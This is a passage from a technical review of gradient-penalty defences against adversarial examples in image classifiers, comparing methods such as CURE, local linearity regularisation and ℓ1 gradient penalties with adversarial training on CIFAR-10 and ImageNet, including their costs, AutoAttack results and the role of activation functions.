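The ℓ2 penalty treats all directions in pixel space alike, while attacks favour some over others. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, therefore use

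(λ/2) · gᵀΣg

where Σ is the covariance matrix of attack perturbations, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values tends to change together. The expression gᵀΣg is the average of (g · ξ)² over perturbations ξ with that covariance, or in other words the average squared first-order change in the loss. If Σ is the identity matrix, the penalty is the ordinary squared ℓ2 norm.

The three-value image from before has the gradient (0.6, −0.3, 0.1). If perturbations move each value up or down by 0.1 independently, gᵀΣg is 0.0046. If they move all three values together by the same amount, it is 0.0016, because the negative entry cancels part of the effect. For the gradient (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), independent moves again give 0.0046, but joint moves give 0.01. A designer who expects attacks that move the values together would want to penalise the second gradient more.

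Roth and colleagues derive the formula from training on noisy images. They expand the loss to second order in the noise and drop the terms with second derivatives of the class probabilities, because these terms average out if the classifier is close to ideal. The formula therefore describes an average over random perturbations with the same covariance as attacks, not the worst case for a particular image.

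During training, Roth and colleagues compute attack perturbations for each batch and update Σ as a running average, with a weight of 0.1 on the new batch. The full matrix for CIFAR-10 would have 9.4 million entries, so for large images they store the covariance as a function of the distance between two pixels. They tried building Σ from PGD perturbations, FGSM perturbations, raw loss gradients and the signs of those gradients, and the choice made almost no difference to performance. Using the loss gradients saves computation, because the penalty needs them anyway and there is no need to run an attack.

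### Penalising the change in the gradient

Curvature regularisation, or CURE, targets the error of the linear approximation more directly. The curvature of the loss at an image is described by its Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, avoid computing H by using the fact that its product with a direction z needs only two gradients:

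Hz ≈ [∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)] / h

Averaging ‖Hz‖² over random directions would measure the curvature in all directions at once, but each direction needs another gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that only a few directions have large curvature and that the input gradient tends to point towards the steepest-curving one. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel), the average alignment was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. Two random directions would score about 0.02. They therefore use a single direction, the signs of the gradient scaled to length 1, and add this penalty to the loss:

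λ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The step h cannot be too small. The raw scores of a ReLU network have no curvature between switching points, so a very small h, like an exact Hessian, would miss the bends that an attacker meets a little further away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from a network that has already had ordinary training, raise h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs (passes through the training set), and keep it there for the remaining 15.

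CURE penalises a difference between gradients, while Finlay and Oberman penalise a difference between losses. A loss that is steep but linear in the input would therefore incur no CURE penalty. Updating the weights with CURE still requires differentiating through the gradients in its penalty, as in double backpropagation.

In *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) search for the direction of greatest curvature instead of assuming it. They use ten optimisation steps for every wrong class. With ten classes, that makes 90 steps per image, and each step takes about as much computation as backpropagation. They tested the method only on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images.

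### Penalising the worst linear error

Local linearity regularisation, from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measures the approximation error across the whole budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x)|

This is close to Finlay and Oberman's ω(ε), but it concerns one image instead of the worst image, and it counts errors in both directions. The loss cannot change by more than |δ · ∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x) for any perturbation δ within the budget, and Qin and colleagues penalise both parts:

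L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ* · ∇L(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linear error. To find it, the software starts at a random point within the budget and takes a few PGD steps, as in adversarial training, except that the steps increase the linear error instead of the loss. The method needs a smooth loss, so Qin and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it.

The last term is partly redundant because cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores, so a perturbation that changes the scores a lot tends to produce a linear error too. Qin and colleagues use this to show that |δ · ∇L(x)| is approximately bounded by √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct class. If p is 0.9 and γ is 0.02, the first-order change is at most about 0.21. Keeping the gradient term still improved robustness in their tests, especially on ImageNet.

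The method runs an inner search, so it saves time only if that search can be short. Short searches don't work in ordinary adversarial training. Qin and colleagues found that networks trained against one or two PGD steps developed very uneven loss surfaces, with γ around 10, compared with around 0.1 for four or more steps. Short attacks failed against these networks, but longer ones succeeded. When γ was penalised, two steps gave γ values similar to those from adversarial training with 20 steps. On ImageNet, they used two steps for their method and 30 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, however, their method used 10 or 15 steps, more than the seven in the adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues.

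### What the penalties cost

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compare how much computation each method needs by counting passes through the network. Ordinary training takes two passes per batch, one forward and one backward. Adversarial training with three PGD steps takes eight, because each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass before the final update. A gradient penalty with double backpropagation takes five. The forward pass and first backward pass are two of these, which leaves three for the second backward pass, which has a longer record of operations to go through.

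Their measured times fit this count closely. On the same eight graphics processors, a batch took 0.749 seconds with ordinary training, 1.848 with the penalty and 2.943 with three-step PGD adversarial training. Training with the penalty therefore took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and 63% as long as adversarial training. They ran double backpropagation on a Swin Transformer, a large modern image network, so the method now works beyond the limits that Finlay and Oberman saw in 2019.

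By the same count, training against K attack steps takes 2K + 2 passes. A gradient penalty therefore takes more passes than training against FGSM (four) but fewer than training against two steps (six). The number of passes it saves depends mostly on how many attack steps the designer would otherwise have used.

The finite-difference method also takes about five passes, two forward and three backward, but none of them involves second derivatives. Finlay and Oberman found it roughly 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST networks and 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives total or per-unit training times from four papers. Hardware and networks differ between rows, so only times within the same row can be compared.

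| Penalty | Data | Ordinary training | With the penalty | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ1 norm, finite differences (Finlay and Oberman) | CIFAR-10 | 2.06 hours | 5.15–5.22 hours | 10.82–12.10 hours (7 steps) |
| Squared ℓ2 norm, finite differences (Finlay and Oberman) | ImageNet | 20.30 hours | 32.60–33.87 hours | not run |
| ℓ1 norm, double backpropagation (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.749 s per batch | 1.848 s per batch | 2.943 s per batch (3 steps) |
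| Local linearity, 2 steps (Qin and colleagues) | ImageNet | not given | 7 hours | 36 hours (30 steps) |
| Jacobian norm, random projection (Hoffman and colleagues) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 1 | about 1.3 and 2 times as long | not given |

Local linearity regularisation used one-fifteenth of the attack steps but took about a fifth of the time, since each update still has to compute the loss, the penalty and their derivatives. For CURE, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes to compute the penalty, compared with about ten for a strong attack. They may save more time by fine-tuning an existing network for 20 epochs, since adversarial training usually starts from scratch.

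*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) presents a method that uses no input gradients. It relies on the fact that a ReLU layer turns its input z into ½(z + |z|), where |z| is the mirror image of z under a Householder reflection. Writing every ReLU layer this way splits the network, near a given image, into a part that is the same for all images and a correction that involves a few directions, at most one per ReLU layer.

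To find how these directions affect the output, the software takes the difference between a layer's values before and after the ReLU. It passes that difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out, which gives a vector of scores φ for each layer. The penalty is

λ · Σ over layers of L(f(x) + rφ, f's own prediction)

where f(x) is the vector of the network's actual scores and r is a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty is large if adding a multiple of φ would change the prediction. Computing it takes extra partial forward passes and then a single backward pass for the weights.

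On MNIST, an epoch of Johnson and Rim's method took 12.7 seconds, compared with about 5.4 for ordinary training and 110.5 for training against 40 PGD steps. Johnson and Rim equate their method's computation to about 2.8 PGD steps. Their method took about 2.4 times as long as ordinary training, almost the same ratio as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured for double backpropagation, so avoiding input gradients has not yet made a penalty clearly faster than computing them. The extra forward work also grows with the number of layers, and max-pooling, a common operation that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, has to be rewritten as additional ReLU layers. Johnson and Rim also chose their final network as the best of 25 training runs with different starting weights, which the time per epoch does not reflect. The method matched PGD training only at small budgets.

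## How much do gradient penalties help against strong white-box attacks?

Networks trained with a gradient penalty keep part of their accuracy under strong white-box attacks, while ordinary networks keep almost none. In most direct comparisons, gradient-penalised networks are still 2 to 13 percentage points less accurate under attack than adversarially trained networks. Penalties that control only the direction of the gradient have done much worse, and one gave almost no protection.

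### The first results on CIFAR-10

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned two residual networks with CURE, their penalty on the change in the gradient, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The larger one, a Wide ResNet, kept 41.4% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues. The smaller one, a ResNet-18, kept 36.3%, compared with 43.7% with adversarial training. With ordinary training, both networks fell to 0.0%.

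They also checked the larger network for gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps to 40 or 100 lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%. They then ran SPSA, a query attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points, and the network's accuracy was 44.5%. On most images the two attacks pushed the network about equally close to an error. If the network's own gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have found many adversarial examples that PGD missed.

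A year later, Finlay and Oberman tested their finite-difference penalty with a more varied set of attacks. They ran PGD and three other attacks on each of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and kept the closest adversarial example from the four.

- The Carlini-Wagner attack also uses gradients, but its loss compares the raw scores, so it still works when the network is very confident.
- The Boundary attack uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves towards the original.
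- The LogBarrier attack also starts from a wrongly classified image, but uses gradients to approach the original.

PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other three attacks found it for a significant share. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have made the networks look more robust than they were. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Training | Error, no attack | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
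|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% |

At 2/255, the stronger penalty did better than adversarial training with 8/255 attacks and came within 1.67 points of adversarial training with 2/255 attacks, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 images. At 8/255, robust accuracy with the penalty was 41.31%, which is 12.67 points lower than with adversarial training at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points. That is about right for the network trained with 2/255 attacks, but too low for the one trained with 8/255 attacks.

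The network with the larger gap also misclassified 16.33% of ordinary images, compared with 9.02% for the other network. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the error at 8/255 by almost 12 points. A larger λ might have cut it further while somewhat reducing accuracy on ordinary images, but Finlay and Oberman tried only these two values.

For ℓ2 attacks, the average distance to the closest adversarial example was 0.12 for the ordinary network, 0.81 with a squared ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1, and 0.74 for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. Both adversarially trained networks had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so the comparison favours the penalty. The penalised network also had the highest error on ordinary images, at 20.31%.

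Their ImageNet results were much weaker. They counted a prediction as wrong only if the correct class was not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. By that lenient measure, the stronger ℓ2 penalty reduced the error at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 from 90.21% to 52.79%, but at 8/255 the error was still 95.93%. They did not have the computing time to adversarially train a network for comparison.

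### What happened under AutoAttack

Developers of a defence usually choose the attacks to test it with, and they may stop before finding the most effective one. AutoAttack gave researchers a common test. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran it on two CURE networks obtained from CURE's developers, and on the published network that Qin and colleagues had trained with local linearity regularisation. The figures below are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for the attacks.

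| Network | No attack | Originally reported | Square Attack alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, Wide ResNet | 83.11 | 41.4 | 47.69 | 38.50 |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41 | 36.3 | 43.46 | 33.70 |
| Local linearity | 86.28 | 52.81 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

The larger CURE network lost 2.9 points of accuracy, about as much as the network by Mądry and colleagues. Nine of the 25 networks that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at this budget lost more than ten points, and the worst lost almost 40.

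A small drop is good evidence of robustness because AutoAttack's four attacks work in different ways. A network that seems robust only because one attack fails is likely to be vulnerable to at least one of the others. For the larger CURE network, PGD with automatic step sizes and the usual cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 41.72%, almost exactly the reported figure. The targeted version with the DLR loss left it at 38.50%, and the other attacks did not lower it further.

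AutoAttack changes the local linearity result even less, by 0.03 points. Qin and colleagues had already run a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

Square Attack was seven to ten points weaker than the best gradient-based attack on all four networks. This would be expected if the gradients are useful to an attacker, because Square Attack doesn't use them. On Xiao's network, where the gradients were misleading, Square Attack was stronger than the best gradient-based attack.

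But a network isn't necessarily robust just because a query attack is weak against it. Square Attack was also weak against Chan's network, which AutoAttack broke almost completely. That network's gradients were useful to the attacker. A tester needs the accuracy under the strongest attack as well as the comparison between attacks. For CURE and local linearity regularisation, there is little sign that AutoAttack greatly overestimates accuracy under attack.

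Local linearity regularisation scored 8.8 points higher than the network by Mądry and colleagues and came close to the best adversarially trained networks of the time that used no extra training data. A larger network by Rice and colleagues reached 53.42%, and another, tested at the slightly smaller budget of 0.031, reached 53.08%. But the method runs an inner search, as adversarial training does, so its success is stronger evidence for penalties based on the loss surface around an image than for penalties that use only the gradient at the original image.

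### A plain gradient penalty on ImageNet

In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues were the first to show that a plain penalty on the size of the gradient could compete with adversarial training on ImageNet. They used the ℓ1 penalty and double backpropagation. Starting from a Swin Transformer with ordinary training, they trained it for 100 more epochs, once with the penalty and once with the best adversarial training recipe they knew of, which used three PGD steps. They then tested both networks with AutoAttack.

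| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At an attack budget of 4/255, the gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the training time. The gap in robust accuracy was only 0.42 points at 1/255 and 1.18 points at 2/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that these two gaps might be larger if the adversarial network had been trained for those budgets.

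A stronger penalty narrowed the gap with adversarial training at 4/255 to 3.64 points. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 times the budget, and lowering the weight of the ordinary loss accordingly, increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about 1.5 points.

These figures depend on the network, since the same penalty gave very poor results on one with ReLU units. The gradient norm also changes drastically early in training, and performance collapsed when the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may have contributed to the poor results of earlier attempts.

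Because small gradients can make an attack fail without making the network robust, they ran several further checks on the penalised network.

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised its success rate by only 0.02 points.
- Adding attacks with other loss functions raised it by 0.08 points, for more than five times the computation.
- One hundred steps of ordinary PGD left about 54% accuracy, so AutoAttack was stronger by only two to three points.
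- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. A network that kept its accuracy at very large budgets would have suggested a faulty attack, since an attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the image.

Adversarial examples from another network were also less effective than those made with the network's own gradients. These checks, together with the Square Attack in AutoAttack, make it unlikely that the 51.58% is mainly due to masking.

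Training against FGSM is another alternative to the penalty and takes slightly less computation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same Swin Transformer against FGSM from random starting points, and for the first 43 epochs it was almost as robust as the penalised network, only 0.8 points behind under ten steps of PGD. Its robustness then collapsed, and by epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. The penalised network did not collapse, which is a practical advantage when the designer lacks the computation to train with several attack steps.

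They also combined the two methods by taking the adversarially trained network and training it for one more epoch with the gradient penalty on adversarial images instead of the originals. Robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, so the penalty added little to adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the gradient penalty had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 42.05% for one trained adversarially with three PGD steps. The penalised network was more accurate on ordinary images, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. However, the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline. Another adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Croce and Hein's tests had 43.21% robust accuracy and 83.34% accuracy on ordinary images, both higher than the penalised network's.

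### Penalising the direction of the gradient

An ordinary network's input gradient looks like noise when displayed as a picture, while an adversarially trained network's shows the outlines of the object in the image. This resemblance to the image could be a side effect of robustness or one of its causes. Several groups have tried to find out which by training networks to have image-like gradients without directly penalising the size of those gradients.

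There is a good argument for this approach when the classifier is linear. Suppose a two-class classifier has the score w · x and changes its decision when the score reaches zero. The gradient of the score is w, and the ℓ2 distance from the image to an error is

|w · x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ · |cos(angle between x and w)|

For an image of length 0.7, the distance to an error is 0.7 if the gradient is parallel to the image, but 0.07 if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1. The gradient's length cancels out, so only its direction affects how robust the classifier is on that image.

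The argument is weaker for a neural network, whose gradient changes from place to place and whose scores are not simply the dot product of that gradient and the image. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, rely on a theorem by Etmann and colleagues that gives an upper limit on robustness:

estimated distance to error ≤ |x · g| / ‖g‖₂ + C / ‖g‖₂

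Here g is the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores, and C is a positive constant. If the second term is small, a network can be robust only if its gradient is well aligned with the image. The theorem does not imply the reverse, because improving the alignment raises the upper limit but may leave the actual distance unchanged. The estimate on the left also assumes that the scores are linear near the image.

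Chan and colleagues trained a classifier to have gradients that look like images, using a method they called JARN. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Each training step has four parts.

1. The software adds a little random noise to an image, then computes the classification loss and the input gradient.
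2. A small extra layer, the adaptor, converts the gradient to the range of values found in images.
3. A second network, the discriminator, receives both real images and converted gradients, and learns to tell them apart.
4. The classifier learns to reduce its ordinary loss and, at the same time, to produce gradients that the discriminator mistakes for images.

They found that using the method for only the last quarter of training was enough. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the resulting network had 98.1% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 98.8% on the original images. Accuracy under attack was 0% with ordinary training and 0.02% with the method's random noise alone.

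In hindsight, the MNIST figure was suspiciously high. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 93.2% accuracy under 40 attack steps, and none of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested at this budget exceeded 93.96% under AutoAttack. A network that had never trained on adversarial examples was unlikely to beat all of them while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy under the attack.

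JARN's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 15.5% at 8/255. Croce and Hein reduced this to 0.26% in their AutoAttack results, which list the network under Chan's name. They had to retrain the network with the published code, so they did not test the original, but their version had a high accuracy of 93.79% on ordinary images. PGD with automatic step sizes and the usual loss was enough to reduce robust accuracy to 2.06%. The small robustness in the original test therefore came almost entirely from the weakness of the attack. Chan and colleagues also reported gains from combining JARN with adversarial training, which this re-test does not cover.

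Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had more success with a simpler target. They computed an edge map for each image by adding the squares of its horizontal and vertical rates of change, which gives high values where brightness or colour changes quickly. They then trained a network to increase the cosine between this map and the gradient of a class score. They chose the class at random for each image, favouring classes to which the network assigned higher probabilities.

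On ImageNet, the edge-trained network had 76.80% accuracy on ordinary images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Under the same attack, penalising the size of the gradient gave accuracy 16.56 points higher, while a network with ordinary training classified no images correctly. Since AutoAttack combines gradient-based attacks with a query attack, this result is much better evidence for direction-based penalties than the original JARN results. It does not completely separate the effect of direction from that of size, because training for one can also change the other.

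Two variants of the edge method failed. In one, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to align the gradient of the loss, rather than of a class score, with the edges, but the cosine was still zero after 27 epochs. In the other, they aligned only the gradient's absolute values. Training succeeded, but the network was not robust. Its gradient was large in the right places, but the sign flipped from pixel to pixel. A network's gradient can therefore closely resemble the image without the network being robust.

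A more recent method extends the alignment to the inner layers. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, add this penalty to the loss:

Σ over layers of βᵢ · (1 − cos(angle between Fᵢ and ∇L with respect to Fᵢ))

where Fᵢ is the list of values that layer i produces and βᵢ sets the strength of the penalty for that layer. If the gradient at the input were exactly parallel to the image, any perturbation at right angles to the image would leave the loss unchanged to first order. Lin and colleagues argue that perturbations parallel to the image mostly strengthen or weaken features that are already there, and so do little harm.

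However, an attacker can also perturb the image in directions that are not at right angles to it. The penalty does not limit the length of the gradient, which determines the largest first-order increase in the loss under an ℓ2 budget. The alignment also generalised poorly to new images. In a network with the penalty on its first three layers, the cosine at the first layer was above 0.9 on training images but only 0.54 on test images.

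Lin and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, training each type five times. These are some of their average accuracies, in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42 | 53.17 | 77.86 |
| PGD | 8.28 | 24.62 | 74.57 |
| APGD | 0.12 | 42.52 | 57.82 |
| Square Attack | 8.13 | 27.90 | 57.25 |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00 | 28.04 | 19.35 |
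| AutoAttack | 86.34 | 87.53 | 86.54 |

DeepDefense does much better than adversarial training under most of the attacks, but worse under targeted APGD, the strongest attack on it in the table. The 74.57% under PGD is therefore a poor measure of how robust the network is. The results under targeted APGD also varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.93 points.

The AutoAttack row cannot be right if the attacks had the same budget. AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, which reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, so accuracy under AutoAttack should also be zero, but the table gives 86.34%. Lin and colleagues do not state the budgets for these results, and they tested only images that all of the networks had classified correctly before the attack. So neither the figures nor the gaps between them can be compared with results from other papers.

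DeepDefense has therefore had only a weak test. Its advantage under Square Attack counts in its favour, since misleading gradients cannot explain it. But the result under targeted APGD suggests that it would be less robust than adversarial training under a properly configured AutoAttack. Lin and colleagues doubt that such penalties protect well against attacks that don't use gradients, after finding that all their networks were similarly vulnerable to an attack that changes a single pixel.

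### How the penalties compare with adversarial training in 2026

Adversarial training has improved since the first comparisons. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Their method is a form of adversarial training that decides how to combine several gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and it does not penalise the input gradient. They did not test gradient penalties, but their results provide a recent point of comparison.

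With standard PGD training, Ye and colleagues' largest network had 51.84% robust accuracy. A method that also perturbs the weights during training reached 53.51%, and ExGrad reached 53.98%. These are averages over three runs, and they may be slightly too high because the researchers used PGD accuracy on the test images to choose which stage of training to evaluate.

The older network by Mądry and colleagues has the same architecture but only 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. CURE was 5.5 points behind that network, and it is more than 13 points behind the standard PGD training of 2026, although the CURE network was somewhat smaller. Local linearity regularisation, from 2019, has 52.84% accuracy, which is one point above standard PGD training in these tests and about one point below ExGrad.

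None of these results is the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 59.53% for an adversarially trained Wide ResNet that used additional images. Extra training data can help more than a change of method. Comparing a penalty with adversarial training is informative only if both use similar data and networks of similar size.

On ImageNet, the comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues meets that condition, and the penalty is 4.54 points behind adversarial training at 4/255. In their measurements, a bigger, adversarially trained Swin Transformer had 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.16% for the published adversarially trained network of the size they used for the penalty. They did not train the bigger network with the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty would gain as much from the extra size.

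## Why does the protection fade in some networks and at larger budgets?

A gradient penalty nearly matched adversarial training on a Swin Transformer, but a network with ReLU units trained with the same penalty misclassified most ordinary images. Even where training succeeds, the penalty helps less against larger perturbations, because the gradient at an image predicts the loss less accurately further from that image. The penalty also controls gradients only at the training images, and the first-order argument covers small changes to pixel values but not patches or rotations.

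### Activation functions

The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. The slopes of GeLU and SiLU change gradually. SiLU is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Vision transformers such as Swin use smooth functions like these, while most earlier work on gradient penalties used ReLU.

To isolate the effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained normally on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network. They replaced every ReLU with GeLU in one copy and with SiLU in another. The swap reduced accuracy to 0%, so they retrained both copies for three epochs, and did the same for a copy that kept ReLU. They then trained each version for 50 epochs, once with the ℓ1 gradient penalty and once against three-step PGD attacks.

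| Training | Activation | No attack | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points for the network trained with the gradient penalty, but by only one point for the adversarially trained network. With either smooth activation function, the penalised network was within three points of the adversarially trained one.

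The penalised ReLU network misclassified 83% of images without any attack. During training, its accuracy on ordinary images dropped sharply, while its robust accuracy hardly rose. Its failure was therefore not a hidden vulnerability that only a strong attack could expose. Chan's network did have that kind of vulnerability, since it did well on ordinary images and under weak attacks but failed under strong ones.

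Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. Gradient descent uses a derivative to predict how a small change in the weights will affect the training objective, but this prediction can be wrong in a ReLU network because the penalty is not differentiable everywhere.

The problem appears even in a single unit. Let the score be 2 · max(0, x + b), where b is a trainable weight, and let the image be x = 1. The input gradient is 2 if b is above −1 and 0 if it is below, so the squared penalty is either 4 or 0. The derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero on both sides of −1, so training gets no signal that lowering b would remove the penalty. It also gets no signal before the ordinary loss pushes b up past −1 and the penalty jumps from 0 to 4.

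With SiLU in place of ReLU, the input gradient at b = −1 is 1, and it changes at a rate of 1 per unit of b. Training can use this rate to predict the effect of changing b. In a ReLU network, training can still reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights, but this also shrinks the scores that the classifier needs, which may be why accuracy on ordinary images fell so far.

A gradient penalty can work in networks with kinks. Finlay and Oberman used standard ReLU units throughout, and their more strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 9.02% of ordinary images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with exact penalties. The failure occurred on ImageNet, with a penalty strong enough to compete with adversarial training at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw smooth networks collapse at that strength when the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes, so smoothness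 alone is not sufficient either.

More recent work suggests that an activation function can also be too smooth. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested functions including

σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

The activation function is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its second derivative measures how sharply it bends, and has a maximum of α/2. Yu and colleagues trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with many values of α, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, compared with only 0.5 for SiLU. This range was the same for two network architectures, three kinds of adversarial training and two other formulas for σ, although each setting had only one training run.

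Their explanation is that too little bend in the activation function limits what the network can represent, while too much increases the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the pixels. The best range may also be different for a gradient penalty, because the activation function's second derivative appears directly in the penalty's training signal. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried only GeLU and SiLU, which bend gently and gave almost the same result.

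Smoother units can also reduce curvature with respect to the pixels. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, studied how far a small perturbation can turn the input gradient, using a scale on which 0 means no change in direction. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with ReLU scored 0.61, while one with a smoother activation function from the start scored 0.10. If the predicted probabilities stay the same, these scores correspond to turns of about 36 and 6 degrees.

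A penalty on the squared input gradient also lowered the score, to 0.11, and training with a larger learning rate lowered it to 0.10 without extra computation. The scores varied widely between images. Mehrpanah and colleagues were studying explanation maps, which show the pixels that a prediction depends on, so they did not measure whether the predictions changed under attack.

### Larger budgets

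All classifiers lose accuracy as the budget grows, because more images come within reach of an error. A perfectly linear classifier would too. Curvature causes an additional loss. If the loss has curvature κ along the gradient, moving a distance ε in that direction raises it by

ε‖g‖₂ + ½κε²

Raising the perturbation budget ε from 2/255 to 8/255 multiplies the gradient term by 4 and the curvature term by 16. The two terms are equal at ε = 2‖g‖₂/κ, and the curvature term is larger above that budget. A penalty that halves the gradient norm ‖g‖₂ without changing the curvature κ therefore halves the budget above which the curvature term is larger.

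Finlay and Oberman measured both parts on CIFAR-10. In the table, the first-order rise is the average gradient norm multiplied by the ℓ2 distance, and the linear error is their estimate of the largest amount by which the true loss exceeds its linear approximation.

| Training | First-order rise, 0.5 | Linear error, 0.5 | First-order rise, 1.0 | Linear error, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
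| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

With the weaker penalty, doubling the distance made the linear error six times as large, nearly equal to the first-order rise. With the stronger penalty, the error stayed small, but the network was much less accurate on ordinary images. This comparison exaggerates the role of curvature on a typical image, because the linear error is an estimate for the worst image and the gradient is an average. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 allow ℓ2 distances of up to 0.43 and 1.74, so the larger budget extends well beyond the table's range.

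The top-five error of Finlay and Oberman's best ImageNet network rose from 52.79% at a budget of 2/255 to 95.93% at 8/255. Curvature may not be the main reason, because a perturbation of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image can have an ℓ2 length of 12.2, while the average ℓ2 distance to an error in this network was 1.75. A linear loss with the same average distance would probably fail on most images too. Finlay and Oberman measured the linear error only up to a distance of 1, where it was 0.021 compared with a first-order rise of 0.27. The penalty also used the ℓ2 norm, whereas the attack had an ℓ∞ budget.

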